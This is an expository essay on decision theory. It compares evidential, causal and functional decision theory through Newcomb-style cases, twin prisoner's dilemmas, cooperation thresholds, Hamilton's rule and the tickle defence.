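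Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Under CDT or EDT, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying once she is in town. She knows this in advance, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. The puzzle has the same structure as the transparent boxes, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that these intuitions depend too much on how one tells the story. But a traveller who didn't pay would also be cheating someone who had saved her life, and that may be why people think she should pay.

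MacDermott and colleagues separate updatelessness from FDT's logical graph, combine each with the other theories, and find that the two features have different effects.

| Theory | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Two full transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Cooperate | Take both |
| CDT | Defect | Take both |
| FDT without updatelessness | Cooperate | Take both |
| Updateless EDT | Cooperate | Take one |
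| Updateless CDT | Defect | Take one |
| FDT | Cooperate | Take one |

An updateless causalist, who chooses a policy in advance and judges it only by its causal effects, still defects against a twin. Choosing in advance makes no difference because neither twin has observed anything about the other. The agent has a reason to cooperate only if it also considers the logical or evidential link between its choice and its twin's.

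EDT and FDT also disagree about links that are merely statistical. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so by EDT she should pay.

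Under FDT, she should refuse. In her graph, the output of her procedure affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. A policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house is sound and never saves the house. A causalist also refuses, because paying can't affect the termites.

### Objections to updateless choice

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). In one of Schwarz's cases, a man can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed and that avoiding it "isn't on the table". Among people who face this choice, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the cases in which they are never blackmailed.

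In Schwarz's Procreation case, the other run of the same reasoning happened a generation earlier. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. But he already exists whatever he decides, so a causalist in his position would not have children and would have a better life.

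*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a starker example. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion planted the bomb because it predicted that she would go right, and it wrote a note telling her so. According to FDT, she should take the left box, because if her decision procedure gave that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should tell an agent who is certain what each option will bring to take the better one, and FDT fails this requirement.

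In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, answers that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. We can then judge a policy by its expected utility over everything that might have happened. By this standard, going left saves $100 in nearly every case and leads to disaster about once in a trillion trillion. Another commenter points out that the case does not specify whether the agent in the predictor's simulation saw a bomb. If she saw none, an updateless agent can survive by planning to go left when the box is safe and right when it isn't.

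Demski's answer explains why someone would want such a policy before the predictor acts, but it doesn't clearly give the woman looking at the bomb a reason to follow it. MacAskill would therefore assess acts and agents separately, so that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperative person. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, likewise holds that decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. One reader replied that this wins the argument by definition. Cooperation between twins depends on the logical node but not on how this dispute is resolved.

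### Supposing that a computation came out differently

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the central difficulty in symbols. Let *f* be the agent's decision procedure and *x* her situation, and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *b*. To compare her options, she has to ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) were *c*. But *f* is a fixed function, so *f*(*x*) can no more equal *c* than 507 divided by 13 can equal 49. A claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual. There is no accepted account of which logical counterfactuals are true, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

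Schwarz explains why the usual tools fail. In a mathematical proof, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then by supposing that it recommends two, one can derive that Box 2 is empty, that it holds a million and that it contains a round square. The agent also can't easily keep her credences consistent under this supposition, because she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic but has to accept something they rule out.

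Soares and Fallenstein ran into the first problem when they tried to make the theory precise. They describe an idealised procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searches for a proof that some policy leads to each, and selects the first policy for which it finds one. Suppose someone applies it to a trivial program that always outputs "low", where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The procedure can prove that the program never outputs "medium". It can then also prove that if the program output "medium", it would earn 3, so it may pick "medium" as the best option. This can't happen when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because a proof that it would not select a policy would lead it to select that policy, contradicting the proof. Even so, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand counterfactuals.

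Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason usefully about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that assumption may turn out to be contradictory. People also manage to think about how their choices bear on what others predict. This reply works best while the agent is unsure what she will decide, so it is weaker for Yudkowsky and Soares's model agent, who knows the theory well enough to be almost certain of her own choice.

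They also argue that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act, yet a causalist has to imagine her performing others. This problem seems less serious, though, because a world in which Anna acts otherwise need not contain a contradiction, even though it isn't the actual world.

To avoid supposing something impossible, Schwarz suggests supposing that one is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, since such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that this wouldn't change what a predictor expects of her actual function. To keep the prediction tied to her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the original problem.

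MacDermott and colleagues also note that a researcher can learn about causes by assigning acts at random, but no known experiment shows what would follow from a change in a logical fact. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only ordinary conditional credences, and its advice seems to differ from FDT's only in cases that philosophers suspect are ill-defined. An agent who wants to cooperate with her twin may therefore not need logical counterfactuals if she has good conditional credences about what the twin will do.

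### When two procedures count as the same

An exact copy of an agent runs the same procedure she does, but it is unclear how much another agent can differ and still run it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to recognise the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Other agents may base their choices on a rough model of her without running her algorithm. The opponent who matches her 80 percent of the time is an easy case, because one rule accounts for the matches and a separate random event accounts for the exceptions. There is no such clear division between people who share only some of their reasoning.

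MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator works like a familiar one, except that it puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when the familiar one does not. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the foreign machine computes something different, but if it means "positive" there, the two machines do the same sums in different notations. Nothing in the machines settles which description is right. On this view, whether Ben runs Anna's procedure depends on how someone chooses to interpret what goes on in his head.

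A loose standard of sameness could also make too many things count as copies of the agent's algorithm. Under a suitable interpretation, some process in the American economy might match it. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision, even though such changes are plainly irrelevant to a choice between boxes.

A strict standard causes the opposite problem. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor may do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent would treat the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. If one gradually changed the predictor from a simple statistical rule into a full simulation, some tiny change would have to flip FDT's advice.

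Demski accepts part of this. FDT was meant to name a family of theories, so some of its vagueness is deliberate. A defender could also agree that the agent should take both boxes against the predictor who relies on nationality. Demski adds that other theories face similar puzzles about agents that are computer programs. This is a fair point about programs, but FDT has a special difficulty with people. EDT can count a correlation whatever its source, but to apply FDT to two sisters with the same upbringing, one would first have to decide whether they share a procedure or only a set of habits.

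### Beliefs about dependence that nothing corrects

Two agents who both accept that logical links matter may still disagree about which links exist. A further objection, from work on cooperation between AI systems that never communicate, holds that they may keep disagreeing however much experience they gain. The objection applies to EDT as well as FDT, because an EDT agent also needs credences about what the other agent would do given each of its own choices.

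Two agents who disagree about the product of two numbers can calculate it, but if they disagree about what one program would do if another gave a certain output, they can check only if the second program actually gives that output. An agent who considers ten options learns how good her prediction was only for the one she takes. Two capable agents could therefore agree on every mathematical fact that either has tested and still disagree about the choices they never made.

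Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, know each other's code, but neither can simply run the other's to see what it will do, because they are about equally complex. Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes will lead to cooperation, so she tries to predict how Bob would respond. Using rules of thumb that have worked well on other mathematical questions, she finds patterns in his code suggesting that he would respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob has considered the same question with different rules of thumb and concluded that he would respond in kind. He sees that Alice has made no commitment, and they fail to cooperate. Because Alice never committed, neither prediction was tested, so both programs keep their rules of thumb and can fail in the same way next time.

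Each of the obvious remedies has a weakness:

- **Modelling the other agent's rules of thumb.** Alice could try to work out how Bob thinks about such questions. This may take a great deal of computation, and she would still be asking what Bob would do if she committed.
- **Talking it over.** Alice could announce, "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob then knows that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to judge what it would do if he said the word.
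- **Relying on proofs.** Programs can sometimes cooperate by proving things about each other's code. An agent that runs on rules of thumb would first have to use them to judge whether adopting such a method would turn out well.
- **Experimenting at random.** If Alice sometimes committed at random, she would find out how Bob responds. This is the most direct remedy, but random acts can be costly and can also upset cooperation that is already working.

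The agents also need such beliefs, because Alice's choice, like Anna's, is evidence about the other agent only while she is unsure what he will do.

The objection's proponent is still fairly optimistic, and gives about a 20 percent chance that this problem would defeat highly capable agents whose only aim was to coordinate. Such agents might all arrive at similar rules of thumb because those rules best predict ordinary mathematics. An agent's belief that a near-copy will act as it does is especially safe, because the agent constantly tests that belief through experience with similar programs. Agents that developed separately and are alike only in some abstract respect are more likely to disagree.

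## How strong must the link be before cooperation pays?

For a self-interested evidentialist, the required confidence depends on the payoffs and can be calculated from them with one formula. In Lewis's game, Anna should stay silent if she is more than 50.05 percent confident that Ben will match her, while the prisoners facing years in jail needed to be more than two thirds confident.

### The general threshold

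Game theorists label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. A player gets T (temptation) if she defects while the other cooperates, R (reward) if both cooperate, P (punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if she cooperates while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Let *p* be the probability that the players choose alike, and assume again that it is the same whichever act she performs. By EDT, her options are worth:

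- Cooperating: *p*R + (1 − *p*)S
- Defecting: *p*P + (1 − *p*)T

Cooperating is better when *p*(R − P) > (1 − *p*)(T − S), which rearranges to

*p* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

By cooperating, she would gain R − P if the other player were certain to match her, and lose T − S if he were certain to do the opposite. The larger the loss compared with the gain, the more confident she has to be of a match.

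In Hofstadter's two-player game, the payoffs are $5, $3, $1 and $0, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71. At that probability, cooperating and defecting are each worth about $2.14. At 0.8, cooperating is worth $2.40 and defecting $1.80.

The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P. The difference between them is (T − R) + (P − S), which is what a player loses by cooperating with a cooperator plus what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. In Lewis's game, each of these losses is $1,000, while T − S and R − P are both about a million dollars, so the threshold is barely above one half. The threshold approaches 1 when mutual cooperation is hardly better than mutual defection. If the reward in Hofstadter's game were $1.10 instead of $3, a player would need to be 98 percent confident of a match.

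The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory of behaviour, subjective expected relative similarity, on the same formula. A player estimates the probability that her opponent will choose as she does, and cooperates if it exceeds the game's "similarity threshold", which is the fraction above. The estimate is subjective, so two players may hold different estimates about each other. The threshold varies between games, so the same opponent may be similar enough for cooperation in one game but not in another. Fischer offers the rule both as advice and as a prediction of behaviour, and experimenters have tested the prediction.

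### Why a high rate of matching is not enough

Two people can often choose alike without any link between their choices. Suppose Anna and Ben each cooperate 95 percent of the time, independently of each other. Their choices match about 90 percent of the time, well above Hofstadter's 5/7, yet Anna learns nothing about Ben from her own choice. The threshold doesn't apply here because the chance of a match depends on her choice. It is 95 percent if she cooperates and 5 percent if she defects.

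A better measure is Δ (delta), the probability that the other agent cooperates given that I do, minus the probability that it cooperates given that I do not. For Anna and Ben, Δ is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. If the chance of a match is the same for both acts, Δ equals *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a threshold of 5/7 for *p* becomes 3/7 for Δ.

Δ is most useful when helping costs the helper a fixed amount *c* and gives the other player a fixed amount *b*, whatever the other player does. Let *h* be the probability that he helps given that she does, and *k* the probability that he helps given that she doesn't. Her options are then worth:

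- Helping: *hb* − *c*
- Not helping: *kb*

Helping is better when (*h* − *k*)*b* > *c*, that is, when

Δ × *b* > *c*.

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If *b* is ten times *c*, she should help whether helping raises her credence in his help from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.9. Lewis's game has this form because Anna's silence always costs her $1,000 and gives Ben $1,000,000, so Δ needs to exceed only 0.001. If she also cared about Ben's money, a weaker link, or no link at all, would be enough.

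Hofstadter's payoffs do not have this form, because cooperating costs $2 against a cooperator but $1 against a defector. Cooperating is better when 3*h* > 5*k* + (1 − *k*), or equivalently when Δ > (1 + *k*)/3. The required link grows with the chance that he cooperates if she defects. If that chance is zero, Δ must exceed one third. If it is above one half, no link is strong enough, because she then expects more than $3 from defecting, and $3 is the most she can get from cooperating.

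### Many weak links

Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's games for twenty players. Each player either cooperates, which gives every other player $2, or defects, which gives the defector $5. If all cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose a player has the same Δ with each of the other nineteen. If she cooperates, she expects 19Δ more of them to cooperate than if she defects, and each additional cooperator is worth $2 to her. She gives up $5 by cooperating, so cooperating pays when 38Δ > 5, which means Δ must exceed 5/38, or about 0.13. At Δ = 0.2, she expects 3.8 more cooperators, worth $7.60.

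With only one other player, cooperating could never pay, even between exact copies, because she would give up $5 to receive at most $2. The link she needs becomes weaker as the number of players grows:

| Other players | Δ needed with each |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No link is strong enough |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 19 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 |

The links can differ in strength as long as their sum exceeds 2.5, since she needs to expect 2.5 more cooperators to recover her $5. Three near-copies with a Δ of 0.9 each are enough, even if she has no link with the other sixteen players. Those sixteen also get her $2, at no extra cost to her.

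In another calculation, Oesterheld allows an agent's helpers to be different from the agents she helps. There are *n* agents whose choices match perfectly, and each can either gain *c* or give *b* to each of *k* agents drawn at random from the group. If all of them help, each agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from any one helper. With *n* helpers, she can expect to receive *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*, so she should help when *kb* > *c*. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the group or the number of outsiders who never help anyone.

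Very small links can add up to a lot when there are many agents. If each of a billion agents is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate given that one player does, her cooperation is evidence of ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld distinguishes this from betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. As long as the other agents decide mostly independently of one another, some extra cooperation is very likely. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. With many agents, however, small errors in Δ can greatly change the result. A player with a thousand others would have to tell a link of 0.003 from no link, and it is hard to see how she could do that by reflecting on how alike they are.

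The links also depend on what a player doesn't know. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players. When one of them hands in a card marked for cooperation, the worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Each Δ falls to about zero, so she should defect. She should also defect if told that all the others will cooperate. If the worker gives everyone this accurate information, they all defect, and each gets $5 instead of $38. An updateless player would cooperate whatever the worker told her.

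### Negative links

If another player is less likely to cooperate given that she does, Δ is negative and counts against cooperating. Suppose her Δ is 0.3 with each of ten other players and −0.2 with each of the remaining nine. The ten positive values add up to 3, which would be enough to make cooperating worthwhile, but the nine negative values bring the sum down to 1.2, so she should defect.

Oesterheld doubts that negative links are common, because most people who learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise their estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. Negative links across a whole group are also limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld derives a lower limit for the average covariance, a measure of how much two choices vary together. If twenty players are all equally likely to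 cooperate, this limit implies that the sum of a player's nineteen links, averaged over the players, can't be below −1, though it can be as high as 19.

These are averages, so a single contrarian could still have a negative link with everybody else. A player can therefore rely on the limit only if she has no reason to think she is unusual.

### The same inequality in biology

In 1964 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that a gene that causes its carriers to help others spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is how many more offspring the recipient has because of the help, *c* is how many fewer the helper has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. In *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, relatedness is the probability that a gene sampled from the helper matches the recipient's because both inherited it from a common ancestor.

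Relatedness can also measure how much more likely altruists are than selfish organisms to have altruistic partners. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, consider a population of altruists, which help their partners, and selfish organisms, which don't. If a fraction *x* of the population are altruists, an altruist has an altruistic partner with probability *r* + *x*(1 − *r*), and a selfish organism has one with probability *x*(1 − *r*). For example, if *x* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05. The difference is always *r*, so relatedness is the same quantity as Δ, with inherited types in place of choices.

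Biologists also have to distinguish a link from mere similarity. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* describes a common measure of relatedness. Biologists take the probability that the two partners carry the same version of the gene, subtract the probability for two random members of the population, and divide by the largest value this difference could have. If nearly everyone carries the same version, partners nearly always match, but their relatedness may still be zero, just as the link between Anna and Ben may be zero when both nearly always cooperate.

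The correlation doesn't have to come from kinship. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Hamilton's rule in its most general form also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognise and favour one another.

Biologists also need more than one number when costs and benefits don't simply add up. Okasha and Martens let each of two altruists gain an extra *D* when they meet, which adds *D* × (*r* + *x*(1 − *r*)) to the left side of the rule. Subtracting $1 from every payoff in Hofstadter's game makes mutual defection worth nothing and gives a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a *D* of −1. The extended rule then gives the same condition as before, Δ > (1 + *k*)/3. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) describes a more general version by Matthijs van Veelen, which allows any number of further terms for non-additive effects.

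### Correlated games and *homo moralis*

In evolutionary game theory, strategies spread when they earn more on average than their rivals. Standard models pair individuals at random, so cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, and defectors do better. In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied games in which individuals tend to meet others of their own kind. In these games, a strategy's average payoff weights each possible encounter by its probability given that strategy. Jeffrey's theory of desirability uses the same calculation, and in the helping game it again implies that cooperators do better when Δ*b* > *c*.

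Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences would evolve, rather than which strategies. A person of the type they call *homo moralis* wants a high payoff for herself, given what her partner does, but she also wants to act in a way that would bring her a high payoff if her partner did the same. She gives the second aim a weight κ (kappa) between 0 and 1, and the first a weight of 1 − κ.

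They prove that, under fairly general conditions, evolution favours a κ equal to the population's "index of assortativity". The index is the probability that a member of the established type meets another of that type, minus the probability that a member of a very rare type meets a member of the established type. It is zero when people meet at random and one half for siblings. In the helping game, *homo moralis* helps when κ*b* > *c*.

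Alger and Weibull also work through payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, which are Hofstadter's with 2 added to each. *Homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most one quarter and always cooperates if it is at least two thirds. In between, she randomizes and cooperates more often as κ rises. She cooperates half the time when κ is 3/7, which is the value of Δ for a 5/7 chance of matching.

Still, *homo moralis* reasons differently from an evidentialist. In the helping game, she helps when κ*b* > *c*, whatever she expects her partner to do, so she would help even a partner she knew to be selfish. A self-interested evidentialist would stop helping once she knew her partner's choice, because Δ would then be zero. *Homo moralis* has evolved a preference for acting in a certain way, whereas the evidentialist wants only her own payoff and helps because doing so is evidence that her payoff will be higher.

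### From a population to one agent

The shared inequality shows that when Δ*b* > *c*, those who help do better on average than those who don't. It also explains how helping can spread through a population in which nobody reasons about it. But it doesn't follow that any one individual would do better by helping.

Okasha and Martens describe an experiment that shows the difference. They pick a selfish organism at random, turn it into an altruist and leave its partner unchanged. Suppose an altruist loses 1 unit and its partner gains 3, one organism in ten is an altruist, and relatedness is one half. Altruists get 0.55 × 3 − 1 = 0.65 on average and selfish organisms get 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so altruism spreads. But the organism in the experiment loses 1 whichever partner it has, because changing its type doesn't change its partner's.

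A causalist will see this as the twin prisoner's dilemma, with Anna in the organism's place. The biological result therefore can't settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, because selection depends on the averages and the two theories disagree about whether an agent's choice should.

Hamilton's rule also has a causal interpretation that doesn't apply to a selfish evidentialist. One can add up either the help an organism receives, which correlates with its type, or the help it gives, weighted by relatedness. The two sums are mathematically equivalent, but *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* defends the view that only the second separates the causes properly, and draws an analogy with causal decision theory. In the second sum, helping a relative causes copies of the helper's genes to spread. Anna's silence also causes a benefit, but it goes to Ben, whom she is assumed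 not to care about.

Some of the rule's generality comes from how *b* and *c* are defined. Allen explains that biologists often choose them by fitting a straight line to data on a change that has already happened. This guarantees that *rb* > *c* exactly when the trait has spread, so the rule predicts nothing new. An agent deciding whether to help needs to know her Δ before she acts, so she can't work it out from the result.

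The agent also can't take Δ directly from a population. The relatedness in Okasha and Martens's model describes organisms about which we know only whether they are altruists. An agent usually knows much more about herself, including how she was brought up and how strongly she is inclined to help. Helpers may tend to meet other helpers because they share a background, but if she already knows her own background, she may learn nothing more about her partner from her decision to help. She has to use the Δ that remains given everything she knows.

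## Is a choice still evidence once the agent knows its own motives?

An agent who knows why she is inclined to help may learn little from choosing to help. If her choice adds nothing to what she already knows from her motives, her Δ is zero, and EDT gives her no reason to cooperate even with a twin. Some philosophers have argued for this conclusion, partly because the same reasoning defends EDT against its best-known counterexample.

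### The smoking lesion

Suppose a smoker believes that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that smokers get cancer more often because a gene causes both cancer and a strong wish to smoke. She slightly prefers to smoke and very much wants to avoid cancer. Given her beliefs, quitting wouldn't improve her health, so almost everyone agrees that she should smoke. But smoking is a sign of the gene, so EDT seems to imply that she should stop. This case, the smoking lesion, has the same structure as Nozick's story of the man who avoided an academic career.

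The statistician R. A. Fisher seriously proposed such a gene in 1959, and Jeffrey puts numbers on the idea in the chapter *Decision*. The smoker's credence that she has the harmful version of the gene is 0.3. People with that version carry on smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. We add the assumption that people with the harmful version feel the strong wish and nobody else does.

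Before she knows whether she has the wish, her credence that she will carry on is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If she does carry on, the probability that she has the harmful version rises to 0.27/0.62, or about 0.44. If she quits, it falls to 0.03/0.38, or about 0.08. Her chance of cancer changes accordingly:

| What she knows about her wish | Chance of cancer if she carries on | Chance of cancer if she quits |
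|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| She feels it | 20% | 20% |
| She doesn't feel it | 1% | 1% |

One fact screens off another if the second adds no evidence once the first is known. Here the wish to smoke screens off the act. Quitting is good news only for someone in the top row, and a smoker has presumably noticed her wish to smoke before she weighs the decision. She is therefore in one of the other rows, where smoking is the better choice under EDT.

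### The tickle defence

Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, after a telltale sensation that reveals the hidden cause. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey developed it in the early 1980s, and Ahmed discusses it in part of a chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells wanted an argument that would work even if the smoker felt no craving. If a gene leads a rational person to smoke, it must do so by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best option. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the gene.

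This argument requires a good deal of self-knowledge. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, notes that an agent can follow EDT without knowing what she wants, as long as she chooses the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires. In Schwarz's version of the case, the smoker believes that the gene makes its carriers want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. She lacks the gene but doesn't know it. If she quits, she can be confident that she is safe, so EDT tells her to quit. Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desire by deliberating. Schwarz answers that smoking remains bad news until she has made up her mind, which is too late for the discovery to affect her decision.

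Oesterheld's defense of EDT relies less on introspection. The people in the original medical study presumably smoked or abstained without knowing about the gene. Someone who reads the study, applies EDT and quits has a different reason for abstaining, so her abstaining is only weak evidence about her genes. Similarly, a wet lawn is no evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on. This seems a better reply for ordinary cases, as long as the gene doesn't also affect whether people are persuaded by EDT.

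Even if a choice stops being evidence during deliberation, the agent may be left with a false belief. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a cinema-goer who is almost sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement whenever popcorn is available, and that he will go and buy some only if the advertisement has influenced him. Going would be a sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends it. As he becomes convinced that he will go, he also becomes convinced that there is popcorn. By the end of his deliberation, going gives him no new evidence, but he goes to buy popcorn that he had every reason to think had sold out.

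### The same argument applied to twins

If the tickle defence works for smokers, it might also work for prisoners. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, describes how the argument would go. Anna knows her own beliefs and desires and how she reasons from them. Whatever makes Ben's choice resemble hers must work through these, so once she takes them into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about his. She should then inform under EDT, as under CDT.

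The argument is strongest when Anna knows which decision theory she follows. Suppose she is certain that she follows EDT and calculates that silence is the better choice. She now expects to stay silent and expects Ben to do the same. She can imagine informing only as a slip or a whim, and she has no reason to think that Ben would have the same one. She therefore expects him to stay silent whatever she does, so informing would get her $1,000 more, which gives her a reason to abandon her decision. If she instead becomes certain that she will inform, she expects Ben to inform whatever she does. Informing is again worth $1,000 more, so she has no reason to change her mind.

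Jeffrey once turned this into a rule. A choice is "ratifiable" if it still looks best when the agent supposes she has finally decided on it, and Jeffrey held that rational choices are the ratifiable ones. By this rule Anna should inform. But Bas van Fraassen described prisoners who may fail to carry out their decisions, where whatever makes one slip is likely to make the other slip too. Anna's act then remains evidence about Ben's even when she is certain what she has decided, and only silence is ratifiable. Sobel finds such matching slips implausible, since a stroke that made Anna press the wrong button would be no reason to expect Ben to have one. Jeffrey nevertheless gave up the rule.

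An evidentialist's deliberation may also never reach the point where her choice stops being evidence. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent who keeps shifting towards whichever option currently looks better. Her choice is strong evidence while she is undecided, but the evidence weakens to nothing as she approaches certainty either way. Skyrms used Newcomb's problem, but the model also applies to twins. Let *x* be Anna's credence that she will stay silent, and suppose that Δ = 3.6*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.9 when she is evenly torn. With Lewis's payoffs, silence looks better as long as Δ exceeds 0.001, so she moves towards silence until she is about 99.97 percent sure of it. Beyond that point, informing looks better and she moves back, so she remains just short of certainty, in Skyrms's phrase "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on informing only if she starts out almost certain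 that she will inform.

Huttegger repairs the tickle defence by changing one assumption. In Skyrms's model, the evidential link disappears only when the agent is certain what she will do. In Huttegger's, it shrinks as she learns about her own inclinations, even if she remains undecided, and it never comes back. An evidentialist who deliberates this way ends up taking both boxes from almost any starting point. Huttegger accepts that evidential and causal decision theory still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as in van Fraassen's case. The result also depends on the assumption that self-knowledge eventually removes the whole link, which is plausible for a gene that works through a craving but much less obvious for a twin.

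### What a choice adds to a motive

A choice can still be evidence after an agent knows her own motives, because similar agents may share both a motive and a tendency to respond to it in the same way. Her desires and impulses tell her something about what similar agents will do, but her choice also shows how people like her respond to those desires, which she didn't know from the desires alone. Wilkinson (2022) makes this point in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* while arguing for a wider conclusion about risk.

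Suppose Anna knows that she and Ben both want the money and both hate to betray a friend. Suppose also that half of all people with these motives stay silent 90 percent of the time and the other half only 10 percent of the time, and that Anna knows she and Ben belong to the same half but not which one. If she stays silent, her credence that Ben does too is (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82. If she informs, her credence that he stays silent is 0.18. Δ is therefore 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, even though she knows both their motives perfectly.

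The twins differ from the smoker because Ben's choice depends on how he deals with his motives, and he deals with them much as Anna does. Whether the smoker gets cancer depends on the gene, not on how she deals with her craving.

A defender of the tickle argument can answer that the half Anna belongs to is one more fact about her, and that perfect self-knowledge would include it. Δ would then be zero. But she may be able to learn this fact only by thinking the problem through. As Oesterheld observes, a participant in Hofstadter's game doesn't yet know what the rational choice is. Someone could know exactly how both of Altair's ancient calculators work without knowing the product they will display. In the same way, Anna may know her theory, her credences and her values without yet knowing what follows from them, so her answer is still evidence about Ben's.

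This reply seems right about an agent who is still deliberating, but it doesn't help one who has finished and then thinks again. If Anna acts on the result of her calculation, her choice remains evidence about Ben's for as long as she needs it. But it stops being evidence if she treats the result as a forecast of her own behaviour that she can take advantage of, and she should then expect that Ben has done the same. FDT avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the choice being evidence.

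A choice is also evidence only about agents who have similar reasons. Oesterheld imagines a player, Dennis, who wants everyone to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis can't make this the shared policy by choosing it, because the others have no reason to favour Dennis. At most, Dennis's choice suggests that someone called Dana is making an exception for Dana. Similarly, a player who cooperates because of the argument from similarity learns nothing from that choice about people who reject the argument.

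### Does the symmetry argument assume its conclusion?

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that the argument from symmetry assumes what it must prove. The argument excludes the two cells of the payoff table in which the players choose differently, which leaves mutual cooperation as the better of the remaining two. But the analysis is supposed to establish what rational players do, and that requires checking what a player would gain by departing from a proposed solution while the other player keeps to it. Those payoffs are in the excluded cells.

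An evidentialist needs only a credence, formed before she knows which option is rational, that the other player will probably choose as she does, whichever option she takes. This premise doesn't favour either option, and she doesn't have to rule out any cells of the payoff matrix or assume that cooperation is rational. Under EDT, cooperation then has the higher expected utility if the link between the two choices is strong enough.

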